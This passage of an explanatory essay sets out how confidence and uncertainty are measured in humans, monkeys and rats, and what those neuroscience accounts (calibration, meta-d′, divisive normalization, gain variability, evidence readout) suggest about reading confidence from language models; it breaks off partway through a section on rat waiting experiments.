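# What the neuroscience of confidence suggests about whether language models know what they know

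## What confidence is and how it is measured in people and in language models

Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking and using what one finds to control it. Its most studied component is confidence, a person's estimate of the probability that their answer or decision is correct. Psychologists have collected confidence ratings since the early days of laboratory psychology. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, quote one early investigator, Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy generally rise together, but not closely enough for confidence to be a reliable guide to accuracy. Since the late 2000s, neuroscientists have looked for the brain mechanism behind confidence, mostly using visual tasks, which both people and monkeys can do.

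Large language models have renewed interest in the study of confidence. These programs have learnt from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and they answer questions by continuing the text. Their wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as their right ones, so it would be useful to know whether anything inside a model, or in what it writes, distinguishes the two. Researchers have adopted theories and tests from the study of human confidence to find out.

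### Uncertainty, confidence and report

"Knowing what you know" covers several abilities, and it is possible to have one without another. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) distinguishes them using the example of a person judging the tilt of a faint striped pattern. Because the pattern is faint, what the person sees fits a range of angles, some better than others. The width of that range is uncertainty. It is about the state of the world, in this case the tilt, and it exists whether or not the person makes a decision.

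Now an experimenter asks whether the pattern leans clockwise or counterclockwise of some boundary. Once the person picks a side, there is a new quantity to estimate:

confidence = p(chosen side is the true side | what the person saw)

For an ideal reasoner, confidence is the share of the range that falls on the chosen side of the boundary. Suppose the best guess is 5 degrees clockwise of the boundary and the range has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Confidence in "clockwise" should then be 84%. If the boundary were 5 degrees further away, confidence should rise to 98%, even though the uncertainty about the pattern would be the same.

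The person then has to report their confidence, and this step can fail on its own. Fleming and Lau imagine a subject who rates every answer low out of modesty. Those ratings would be useless to the experimenter even if the subject's private estimate were good.

Brain imaging gives some support to the distinction between uncertainty and confidence. In an experiment by Fleming and Bang, volunteers watched a cloud of moving dots and only afterwards saw the boundary they had to judge its direction against. This let the experimenters vary the coherence of the motion and the difficulty of the choice separately. Activity in visual and parietal areas followed coherence, whereas a region towards the front of the brain, the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, showed the pattern expected of confidence in the choice. The evidence about uncertainty is weaker, because coherence is a property of the dots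 and the study did not measure how uncertain the brain's own representation was.

Behaviour often doesn't show whether a subject has judged its own answer. A monkey that opts out of a hard choice may have estimated that its answer would be wrong, or it may just be responding to middling evidence, so Fleming treats such tasks as ambiguous. The same ambiguity arises when a language model declines to answer because its instructions allow it.

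Researchers on language models have often used "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish them much as Fleming does. They define uncertainty as how dispersed the model's predictions are, which has no correct value to check against. Confidence is the model's belief that its answer is correct, so it can be checked against whether the answer is correct. They illustrate the difference with two queries to a small open model. On an opinion question, the model's probabilities were spread over many wordings, but the answers all took the same stance. On a mathematics question, the repeated answers agreed with one another and were wrong, while the model's internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

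Confidence can be accurate without privileged access, which means having information about one's own states that an equally informed outsider lacks. An experienced examiner could predict many of a student's mistakes from the exam paper alone, because some questions are hard for everyone. If the student's confidence predicts the mistakes no better than the examiner does, it may rest on the same public facts. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines introspection in terms similar to privileged access. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes privileged access as what separates metacognition from theory of mind, the ability to work out what is going on in someone else's head.

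### Monitoring and control

Psychologists had a framework for self-knowledge well before the neuroscience of confidence became an active field. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognition into an object level, which remembers or perceives, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring updates that model with information from the object level, while control is the meta level starting, continuing or stopping what the object level is doing. Either process can exist without the other, so a system could register its own states without being able to act on them.

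People's monitoring of their memory is loosely linked to the decisions they base on it. Nelson and Leonesio let students study each item for as long as they liked and told them to continue until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. The students later recalled 49% of the items. They may have misjudged their memories, or judged them well enough and stopped anyway. Recall alone can't distinguish these explanations, so experimenters try to measure monitoring separately from the decisions that follow it.

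Monitoring may be more than one ability. Nelson and Narens report that people's judgements of how hard an item will be to learn, how well they have learnt it, and whether they know something they cannot currently recall are not highly correlated. A test of confidence after an answer therefore cannot replace a test of self-prediction before it.

Nelson and Narens's attitude to self-reports has also lasted. They wanted psychologists to treat introspection as a specialist in optics treats a telescope, studying it to learn what it shows accurately and where it distorts. When a language model puts "90% sure" after an answer, one can likewise study how the number behaves without assuming that it describes anything inside the model.

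### Measuring how well confidence tracks accuracy

First-level ("type 1") performance is how often the answers are right. Second-level ("type 2") performance is how reliably confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A strong student can be poor at judging which of their answers are right, while a weak student may know exactly which answers were guesses.

Calibration compares confidence levels with results. Of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To put a number on the mismatch, Fleming and Lau group the answers by confidence level and average the squared gaps:

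C = (1/N) × Σ Nⱼ (fⱼ − cⱼ)²

Here N is the number of answers, Nⱼ the number at confidence level j, fⱼ the confidence at that level and cⱼ the share of those answers that were correct. A score of zero means perfect calibration. Computer scientists usually prefer the expected calibration error, which averages the absolute size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

Discrimination depends only on how answers rank by confidence, not on the level of confidence. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. In *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung give an example table of 27 correct and 13 incorrect answers, sorted into five bands of confidence. Of the 351 possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer,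 the correct answer is in the higher band in 287. Both answers share a band in another 36 pairs, which each count as half. The AUROC is therefore (287 + 18) / 351, or 0.87. Random confidence ratings would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

A person's confidence can be perfectly calibrated but fail to discriminate between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. In a more extreme version of an example from Fleming and Lau, Ada and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Ada says "70%" every time. Ben says "99%" whenever he is right and "95%" whenever he is wrong.

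| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 97.8% |
| Calibration gap C (0 is perfect) | 0 | 0.27 |
| AUROC (1 is perfect) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Ada is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help find the 30 mistakes because she gives every answer the same number. Ben is wildly overconfident, yet anyone who has seen a few dozen of his answers marked right or wrong can find every mistake by looking for "95%". Relabelling his numbers would fix his overconfidence, but it couldn't make Ada's distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, a common summary that averages the squared gap between stated probability and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), still ranks Ada above Ben. That ranking may suit someone deciding how far to rely on an answerer overall, but Ben's confidence is more useful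 for deciding which answers to double-check.

The AUROC has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on how hard the task is. If a person is purely guessing between two options, the right answers are flukes, and no amount of self-knowledge could pick them out. Signal detection theory, a standard model of simple choices, makes it possible to allow for this. Each look at a stimulus produces an internal response, a single number that varies from trial to trial. Two kinds of stimulus produce two overlapping bell curves of such numbers, and the observer answers "B" whenever the number exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"):

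d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the observer says "B" to a B, and the false alarm rate is how often the observer says "B" to an A. The function z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2.

The model treats confidence as distance from the cut-off, so responses far from it get high ratings. This limits how well the ratings can separate right answers from wrong ones. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) gives the example of an observer with a d′ of 2 who reports high confidence beyond one standard deviation from the cut-off. This observer gives high ratings to 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones. Over all possible confidence thresholds, such an observer reaches an AUROC of about 0.80. On a harder task, where only 70%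 of answers are right, the same perfect self-monitoring yields about 0.67. Comparing raw AUROCs from tasks of different difficulty is therefore a poor way to compare self-knowledge.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal self-monitor would need to produce the confidence ratings a person gave. Dividing it by the person's actual d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the rating. Liu and colleagues interpret ratios above 1, which also occur, as a sign that confidence draws on information beyond what drove the answer, as it might when someone answers in a rush and then reconsiders. Ben would be such a case if his questions had two options, because nobody could reach an AUROC of 1 using only the evidence behind a 70% score. Several researchers doubt that the ratio is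 as independent of task performance and bias as its inventors hoped, and free-form answers from a language model fit the two bell curves it assumes even less well.

### Where to read confidence in a language model

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads in each layer bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. A normalization layer rescales the vector to a standard size before either of them reads it. After the last layer comes one more normalization, and a final matrix converts the result into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary.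 A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top candidate gets 67% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking. At a given temperature, softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so 12, 11 and 10 would give the same percentages. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

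Researchers read confidence off this machinery in four places.

- Token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question the probability of the chosen letter serves as confidence. For open questions, Steyvers and Peters describe a method in which the model first answers and then, in a separate prompt, judges whether the answer is true; the probability of "true" is the score. The probability of a whole written answer is harder to use, since it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: twenty tokens at 90% each come to 12%, however sound the content.
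- Agreement between repeated samples. The researcher puts the same question many times at a temperature above zero and counts how often the answers match. Somebody has to decide what counts as a match, because "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different strings and the same answer. Steyvers and Peters point out the likeness to a theory of human confidence from the psychologist Asher Koriat, on which people feel sure to the extent that the candidate answers they generate agree.
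- Hidden states. These are the residual-stream vectors themselves. A researcher trains a probe, usually a small classifier, to predict from them whether the answer will be correct. A successful probe proves that the information is there. Whether the model makes any use of it is another matter.
- Stated confidence, which papers call verbal confidence. The model writes "I'm not sure" or "70%" when someone asks. This is generated text like any other, and so it also reflects whatever the model has learnt about how people phrase such things.

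The first three are stages of one computation. As Liang and colleagues point out, the hidden state determines the token probabilities, and those determine how answers spread over meanings, so each step can lose information but cannot add any. Token probabilities and the spread of answers are still often easier to use, because a probe needs access to the model's internals and graded answers to learn from.

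### Five accounts of confidence

Theories of confidence in the brain differ over which signal confidence uses and how much processing follows the decision. One account starts with uncertainty, which it locates in divisive normalization and gain. In divisive normalization, each neuron's input drive is divided by the pooled activity of a group of neurons plus a constant to give its response. Gain is the factor that multiplies a neuron's response to its input. In the evidence-readout account, confidence comes directly from the decision variable, the internal quantity that determined the choice, so people feel surer when that quantity is far from the cut-off. In the chosen-evidence account, confidence depends mainly on evidence for the chosen answer and gives too little weight to evidence against it. In the second-order account, which Fleming has developed with Daw, confidence is a partly separate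 evaluation of the decision, with its own noise and sometimes with evidence that arrived too late to affect the choice. In the cue-based account, people can't directly read their own accuracy, so they infer it from signs such as how easily an answer came to mind.

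## The view that normalization and gain carry uncertainty

The first account is that the brain's sensory areas represent uncertainty, since uncertainty exists before any decision. Most of the evidence comes from the primary visual cortex, or V1, where each neuron responds best to lines at a particular tilt. Later areas can estimate the tilt from which neurons respond most, but they also need a measure of how reliable that estimate is. On this account, the same neurons can provide both, because the strength of their responses, or the way the responses fluctuate, depends on how good the sensory evidence is. Divisive normalization would produce that dependence.

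### How normalization keeps proportions and compresses strength

David Heeger proposed divisive normalization in 1992 to explain why V1 neurons do not respond in simple proportion to their input. Their responses level off as a pattern's contrast rises, for example. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* gives a common form of the equation:

Rᵢ = γ Dᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + Σⱼ Dⱼⁿ)

Dᵢ is the drive to neuron i, the input it receives before normalization. The sum runs over a pool of neurons that includes neuron i. The constant σ sets how much drive it takes before responses begin to level off, and γ scales the result. The exponent n is about 2 in V1, according to *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*.

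In 2012, Heeger and Matteo Carandini argued that normalization is a canonical computation, which the brain repeats in many places for different purposes. The first evidence came from V1 in cats. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* describes how researchers then found signs of it in higher visual areas of monkeys, and in humans, where the visual cortex's response to several objects at once is smaller than the sum of its responses to each alone.

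*A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence* (Keung, Hagen and Wilson, 2020) starts from a simpler version, in which n and γ are both 1. Each unit's response is then its own drive divided by the sum of a constant and the total drive. Suppose there are two units, the constant is 10, and a pattern drives the first unit four times as strongly as the second. Raising the pattern's contrast multiplies both drives by the same factor.

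| Drives | Divisor | Responses | Sum of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 20 | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 80 and 20 | 110 | 0.73 and 0.18 | 0.91 |
| 800 and 200 | 1010 | 0.79 and 0.20 | 0.99 |

The first response is four times the second in every row, so their ratio preserves the information about tilt at any contrast. The sum preserves only some of the information about strength, since the first tenfold increase in drive raises it from 0.50 to 0.91 and the next adds only 0.08. If the constant were zero, the sum would be 1 in every row and would carry no information about strength. A later area could therefore use the sum to judge how strong the evidence is, but only while the total drive is not many times larger than the constant.

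### Gain and its fluctuations

In the example above, each unit's gain, or multiplier, is 1 divided by the divisor, so it falls from 1/20 in the first row to 1/110 in the second. The responses still rise because the drives grow faster than the gain falls. Some theorists also use "gain" to mean the overall height of a population's response, which rises with contrast.

Attention can change a neuron's gain even when the image stays the same. Some visual neurons fire more when a monkey attends to a stimulus, so Rabinowitz, Goris and colleagues (2015) hypothesized in *Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations* that attention increases the gain of selected neurons. They also report that attention reduces the gain fluctuations that neurons share.

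Such fluctuations show up when an experimenter presents the same picture many times and the neuron fires a different number of spikes each time. If spikes came at random at a fixed average rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Counts in visual cortex often vary more than that. The modulated Poisson model, which Goris, Movshon and Simoncelli introduced in 2014, attributes the excess to a gain that differs from one presentation to the next:

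variance = m + σ_G² m²

Here m is the mean spike count and σ_G is the standard deviation of the gain, which averages 1. For a neuron with a mean of 20 spikes, a σ_G of 0.10 gives a variance of 24, and a σ_G of 0.25 gives 45.

### Gain variability in macaque visual cortex

Goris and his co-authors originally assumed that σ_G was the same for every stimulus. Goris later worked with Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and others on *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (2020), which proposed that σ_G depends on how uncertain the stimulus is. In their model, the average response encodes a feature such as tilt, and variability in gain encodes the uncertainty about that feature.

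They tested this on existing recordings from nearly 80 neurons in V1 and the neighbouring area V2 of anaesthetized macaques. The monkeys were shown mixtures of drifting striped patterns. Lowering the contrast from 100% to 33% made the overall orientation harder to judge, as did spreading the mixture over a wider range of orientations. The two contrasts and five spreads gave ten conditions, each with 16 directions of drift.

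The team measured uncertainty as the inverse of each neuron's Fisher information, which reflects how precisely an ideal decoder could estimate orientation from that neuron's responses. They calculated it from the average responses alone, so a correlation with gain variability would not arise just because both numbers came from the same measured variance.

In one example neuron, the drop in contrast roughly halved the mean response, cut the Fisher information from 7.03 to 2.46, and raised the gain variability, σ_G, from 0.10 to 0.25. Across the ten conditions, uncertainty and gain variability had a correlation of 0.90 for this neuron and 0.80 after averaging over all the neurons. The typical single neuron was a much less reliable indicator of uncertainty, with a median correlation of 0.49.

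Low contrast creates uncertainty because the neurons' internal noise has more effect when the pattern is faint, while a wide spread of orientations makes the pattern itself ambiguous. Neurons whose gain became much more variable at low contrast tended to respond the same way to wide spread, with a correlation of 0.69. This favours the view that gain variability reflects total uncertainty rather than contrast alone.

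The Fano factor, an older measure that divides the variance of the spike count by its mean, did not track uncertainty. Its average correlation with uncertainty was −0.06, against 0.40 for gain variability. Dividing the modulated Poisson equation by m shows why:

Fano factor = 1 + σ_G² m

An uncertain stimulus raises σ_G but tends to lower the mean spike count m, so the two changes can cancel in the Fano factor. For example, the Fano factor is 1.4 both for a mean of 40 spikes with a σ_G of 0.10 and for a mean of 10 spikes with a σ_G of 0.20.

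The team used a second set of recordings to check whether the signal was specific to the features a neuron encodes. V2 neurons, unlike V1 neurons, respond selectively to visual textures, such as the surface of water. The stimuli were synthetic textures based on 15 photographs, and noise images with the same spectrum but no distinctive texture. In V2, gain was more variable for the noise images, as the model predicted, and in V1 there was no difference. The V2 effect was small, with a median score of 0.063 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a σ_G about 16% higher for noise than for texture.

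### Why a weakly driven pool makes gain less steady

Hénaff and colleagues explain these results by noise in the normalizing pool. The activity of the neurons in the pool fluctuates, so the divisor does too. Noise of a given size changes the response more when the divisor is small. Suppose noise moves the divisor in the two-unit example up or down by 2. With drives of 8 and 2, the divisor varies between 18 and 22, and the first unit's response varies between 0.44 and 0.36, about 10% either side of its usual value. With drives of 80 and 20, the divisor varies between 108 and 112, and the response changes by less than 2% either way.

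The team's equation for the firing rate adds a noise term ε to the divisor:

rate = (D / (β + ΣD + ε))ᵖ

β is the constant and p the exponent. When ε is small, it changes the divisor by a fraction ε / (β + ΣD), and the exponent multiplies the effect of that fraction on the rate by p. If σ_N is the standard deviation of the noise, the standard deviation of the gain is therefore

σ_G = p σ_N / (β + ΣD)

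The fitted values were 2 for p, 0.64 for β and 0.35 for σ_N. With these values, a pool total of 6.4 gives a σ_G of 0.10 and a total of 2.2 gives 0.25, matching the example neuron at high and low contrast. If each neuron in the pool responds to a narrow range of orientations, the pool's total also falls as the orientations spread out, so wider spread raises σ_G just as lower contrast does. The team set σ_N using only the high-contrast conditions and took the other values from the neurons' average responses. The equation then correctly predicted how much gain variability would increase at low contrast.

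This derivation assumes that the noise stays the same size however active the pool is. Noise proportional to the pool's total would reverse the prediction. If it were 10% of the total, a total of 10 would give noise of 1 in a divisor of 20, or 5%, and a total of 100 would give noise of 10 in a divisor of 110, or 9%. The make-up of the pool matters too. The simulations used one fixed pool and the same σ_G for every model neuron, whereas *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* found that normalization in macaque V1 depends on orientation. Neurons also differ in how strongly the pool normalizes them, and the chosen-evidence account uses this difference.

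### Reading gain variability from a population

An animal has to judge a scene from a single look. One neuron's spikes could reveal how variable its gain is in that time only if the gain changed quickly. Hénaff and colleagues counted the same spikes in windows from 62.5 to 1,000 milliseconds. Fast gain fluctuations would average out in the longer windows, but the measured fluctuations mostly did not. A model with slow gain changes fitted better in 85.5% of comparisons. A neuron therefore has roughly one gain value per look, which is not enough to estimate how much its gain varies.

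The team suggested that a later area could compare the simultaneous spike counts of neurons with the same preferred orientation, which sit together in columns in the cortex. The mean count across these neurons estimates m, and the variance estimates m + σ_G² m². Subtracting the mean from the variance and dividing by the squared mean leaves σ_G². This requires only sums, squares and division, which neurons could plausibly perform.

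The evidence that such a readout works comes from simulation. A decoder estimated the stimulus from the spikes of 250 simulated neurons, and its errors in orientation grew with estimated gain variability. The relationship remained substantial when the simulated look lasted less than 100 milliseconds and neurons shared two-thirds of their gain variance. However, the decoder had a considerable advantage because it first estimated the contrast and spread of the stimulus, then looked up the σ_G that the model assigns to them. The simpler method based on columns also recovered the true σ_G, but from idealized neurons.

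Fluctuations that neurons share are hard to detect by comparing the neurons with one another. If all gains rise by 20% together, the neurons keep the same proportions and their gains show no spread. Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015) found in *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability* that a population-wide gain, together with an additive shift, could largely explain the variability shared by neurons in visual cortex.

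### Population codes and sampling

Hénaff and colleagues borrow from two older and better-known theories. One is the theory of probabilistic population codes, which Wei Ji Ma and colleagues introduced in 2006. In this theory, the pattern of activity across neurons encodes a range of possible stimuli, and stronger activity means a narrower range. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) describes how the theory made neural variability part of the code, where earlier work had treated it as a nuisance.

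The simplest case has many independent Poisson neurons with evenly spaced preferred orientations. If each neuron's tuning curve is a bell curve of width w and the population fires N spikes in total, the range of orientations it encodes has a variance of w²/N. With a width of 20 degrees, 16 spikes give a standard deviation of 5 degrees and 64 spikes give 2.5. Adding the spikes from two independent sources then combines their evidence. If these two responses come from independent sources, their 80 spikes together give 2.2 degrees, as probability theory requires.

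Human behaviour offers some support for this. In *A signature of neural coding at human perceptual limits*, Bays (2016) worked out what errors people should make if they decode such a population optimally. When activity is weak, the errors should depart from a normal distribution in a particular way, and people's errors did so for patterns they could barely see. Variation in total spiking could also explain how people's confidence relates to their precision. However, Bays studied human judgements and did not record from neurons, so the spiking was part of the model.

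In the sampling theory, the variability of neural activity represents uncertainty. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) proposes that each momentary pattern of activity in V1 is one guess about what is in the image. The brain makes each guess in proportion to how likely it is to be right, given the image and prior expectations. Activity therefore varies little when a clear image permits few interpretations, and varies widely when a blank screen permits anything the animal expects to see. The paper's model draws a new guess about every 20 milliseconds.

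The theory correctly predicts that variability drops when a stimulus appears and drops further as contrast rises. Changing a pattern's orientation alters the average response but has much less effect on relative variability, which fits the theory because a pattern at 40 degrees is no harder to see than one at 30. Orbán and colleagues set most of their model's parameters from the statistics of natural images and tuned only three to recordings, so fitting alone doesn't explain the match. They also found the drop with contrast in awake macaques. They used the Fano factor, the measure that failed for Hénaff and colleagues, but first matched the mean counts across conditions. When m is equal across conditions, the Fano factor in the modulated Poisson model does follow σ_G.

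Hénaff and colleagues agree with the sampling theory that variability carries uncertainty, and think codes based only on average responses are incomplete. But they agree with population-code theories that uncertainty is read across neurons rather than over time, because slow changes in gain don't look like 50 new samples a second. That argument would be stronger with recordings from awake animals, because anaesthesia produces slow, synchronized fluctuations that can greatly affect measures of variability, as Orbán and colleagues point out.

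### How to tell the codes apart

In a joint review, *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024), proponents of the rival codes compare them and a third family, distributed distributional codes. They report no consensus on how neural activity represents uncertain beliefs. Agreement is difficult partly because the categories overlap. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (2024) notes that a code that samples image features can also count as a population code for orientation.

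One difference between the theories can be tested by experiment. In the standard population code, V1 encodes the likelihood, or how well each possible orientation fits the current input. In the sampling theory, V1 encodes the posterior, which combines that fit with what the animal expected. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (Kuo and Walker, 2026) proposes training animals in two contexts in which different orientations are common, then showing them the same pattern in both.

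Suppose the input indicates 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 10. In one context, orientations cluster around −10 degrees, and in the other around +10, each with a standard deviation of 10. An ideal observer's estimate would be −5 degrees in the first context and +5 in the second. V1 should respond identically in both contexts if it encodes the likelihood and differently if it encodes the posterior.

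To detect the difference, Kuo and Walker would train one decoder to extract likelihoods from the recorded activity and another to extract posteriors. If V1 encodes only likelihoods, the posterior decoder cannot identify which context the animal is in and can at best average the two sets of expectations. This makes its predictions worse by an amount that can be calculated in advance. The contexts have to differ enough for this effect to be measurable, but if they differ too much, hardly any pattern will be common to both. Kuo and Walker derived a formula for the best compromise and tested it on simulated neurons. They also showed that existing recordings, made in a single context, could not settle the question, and nobody had yet run a targeted experiment.

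### How far the evidence goes

The case for gain variability is largely correlational. Weak input both lowers the pool's total and makes orientation hard to judge, so gain could become less steady under uncertainty even if no other part of the brain used that change. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2022) assesses studies of this kind against general criteria for a neural representation. Such criteria matter because a by-product of uncertainty would also correlate with it. A stronger test is whether the signal affects the animal's behavior.

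Hénaff and colleagues proposed testing whether gain variability predicts an animal's errors, ideally over repetitions of an identical stimulus, where only internal noise differs. They could not run this test themselves because their monkeys were anaesthetized and made no choices. Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and colleagues (2024), in *How does V1 population activity inform perceptual certainty?*, studied awake monkeys, but the monkeys only fixated, which does not reveal what they thought they saw. The closest evidence on behaviour comes from an earlier experiment by Walker and others. As Kuo and Walker describe it, likelihoods decoded from V1 helped predict monkeys' choices on individual trials. This supports the idea that V1's information about uncertainty reaches decisions, but the decoder was a flexible neural network, so the result does not show that gain variability carries this information.

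Gain also fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. *Dopamine influences attentional rate modulation in Macaque posterior parietal cortex* fits much the same statistical model to spike counts and interprets the excess variance as changes in arousal and attention. A later area that relied on gain variability would need some way to tell whether it came from drowsiness or a blurred image. The direction of the relationship between gain and uncertainty is also open to dispute. In *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation*, Młynarski and Tkačik (2022) model a brain that saves energy by encoding only what it still needs to know. Feedback turns gain up when the observer is uncertain and down when the observer is sure, the reverse of the simple rule that more activity means more certainty.

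Near-optimal behaviour does not establish that the brain represents the reliability of evidence, though theorists often argue that people could not weigh evidence so well otherwise. In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, Zhang and Geisler (2025) had four people search for a faint target among 19 possible locations. An optimal searcher would account for how visible the target is at each location. But a simulated searcher that treated all locations as equally visible did almost as well, provided local normalization had put the responses on a common scale. Normalization can thus reduce the need to represent reliability.

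Normalization also doesn't account for every kind of decision. Keung and colleagues had 133 people judge which ear had received more of 20 clicks, and a normalization model fitted their choices as well as the leading alternative did. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) reports eight experiments on learning from rewards, with 500 participants, in which a normalization model did poorly. One option was worth about 86 points on average and appeared either with a 14-point option or with both a 14-point and a 50-point option. Dividing by the total gives the 86-point option a value of 86/100 = 0.86 in the pair and 86/150 = 0.57 in the trio, so people who had learnt about it in the trio should later have preferred it less, but they preferred it slightly more. A rule that scales each reward by its position between the lowest and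 highest on offer did better, though it also needed a correction. These experiments concern value and don't challenge the findings in V1, but they weaken any inference that the brain must use divisive normalization whenever it compares options.

Even a complete account of uncertainty in V1 would not explain confidence. In Fleming's example of the tilted pattern, confidence also depended on where the boundary lay. Gain variability could provide how wide the range of plausible angles is, but some other process has to combine that width with the best guess, the boundary and the side the person chose.

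### Predictions for a language model

For a language model, this view predicts that the overall size of some internal activity, or its spread across units, carries uncertainty separately from the pattern that determines the preferred answer. The signal should respond to different sources of difficulty, such as obscure facts and questions with several reasonable readings, by analogy with contrast and spread in V1. It should appear at the layer where the model first represents the matter in question, by analogy with texture in V2. If the model uses the signal, changing it without changing the preferred answer should change how widely repeated answers vary or how often the model abstains.

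Population codes carry over to a model more easily than sampling does, because a population code needs only one pass through the network. Sampling needs activity that varies while the input stays the same, but a transformer that reads the same text twice computes the same hidden states, apart from rounding errors. Its repeated answers differ because the software picks tokens at random from the output probabilities. Hénaff and colleagues' mechanism also depends on noise in the divisor. Normalization layers and softmax do not have this noise, so they may not carry a similar signal even though their equations are similar.

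The view leaves open whether a model can judge its own answers. A model could have an accurate internal signal of uncertainty and still write "90% sure" after a wrong answer, if no later part of the network uses that signal to assess the answer.

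## The view that confidence reads out the evidence behind a decision

On the evidence-readout account, computing confidence in a choice takes very little work beyond making the choice, because the decision variable already indicates whether the choice was close. Researchers call the mathematical version of this idea statistical decision confidence.

Experimenters can't observe the internal evidence for a choice, but they can observe the stimulus, the choice and the outcome. In *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs therefore work out the patterns that a true probability of being correct must produce in these three variables.

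### From evidence to a probability

Take a task with two answers, left and right. The stimulus has a strength s, which is positive when "right" is correct and negative when "left" is correct. As in signal detection theory, the observer receives only a noisy version of it:

x = s + noise

Let the noise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and put the cut-off between the two answers at zero. The distance of x from zero then fixes the probability that the answer is correct. If the experiment mixes all strengths evenly, the formula is

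confidence = Φ(|x|)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations above its mean. A distance of 0.5, for example, gives 69%.

Confidence of this kind is perfectly calibrated by definition. It also carries information that task difficulty does not. Trials of the same strength are equally difficult, but noise puts x far from the boundary on some and close to it on others, and decisions are more often correct when x is far from the boundary.

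### The folded X

The theory's best-known prediction concerns mistakes. Suppose "right" is correct and the strength is s. The average distance from the boundary is different for correct and wrong answers:

mean distance when correct = s + φ(s)/Φ(s)

mean distance when wrong = φ(s)/Φ(−s) − s

Here φ(s) is the height of the bell curve at s. The formulas give these values:

| Strength | Answers correct | Mean distance when correct | Mean distance when wrong |
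|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

On this view, confidence should rise with stimulus strength on correct trials and fall with it on errors. An error on a strong stimulus requires noise large enough to cancel the signal, and noise that large seldom pushes the evidence much further toward the wrong choice, so confidence in the error is usually low. When confidence is plotted against stimulus strength, the lines for correct trials and errors spread apart from a common point.

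In the first row of the table, where the stimulus favours neither side, half the answers are correct but average confidence is 75%, because Φ(|x|) is equally likely to take any value between 50% and 100%. At a strength of 2, 98% of answers are correct but average confidence is about 93%. The observer looks overconfident on hard trials and underconfident on easy ones, despite being perfectly calibrated overall, because the experimenter has sorted the trials by a strength that the observer cannot see. Hangya and colleagues warn that some reports of human overconfidence on hard questions may have the same cause.

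### Rats that wait for a reward

In 2008, Adam Kepecs and others reported confidence signals in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region that helps to predict rewards. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger. Many single neurons fired as models of confidence predicted, and the rats would wait longer for a reward when the models predicted higher confidence. Rats can't describe how sure they feel, so the evidence that these signals reflected confidence was their match with the models. Masset, Ott and colleagues later found, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, that single neurons there encode statistical confidence whichever sense supplies the evidence.

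One of the 2008 tasks gave only a coarse measure of behaviour, because a rat either stayed or started a new trial. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) instead measured how long rats waited. Ten rats did the odour task. They received water for a correct choice after a random delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds, usually a short one, and nothing for a wrong choice. The experimenters also withheld the water after a small share of correct choices to measure how long the rats would wait.

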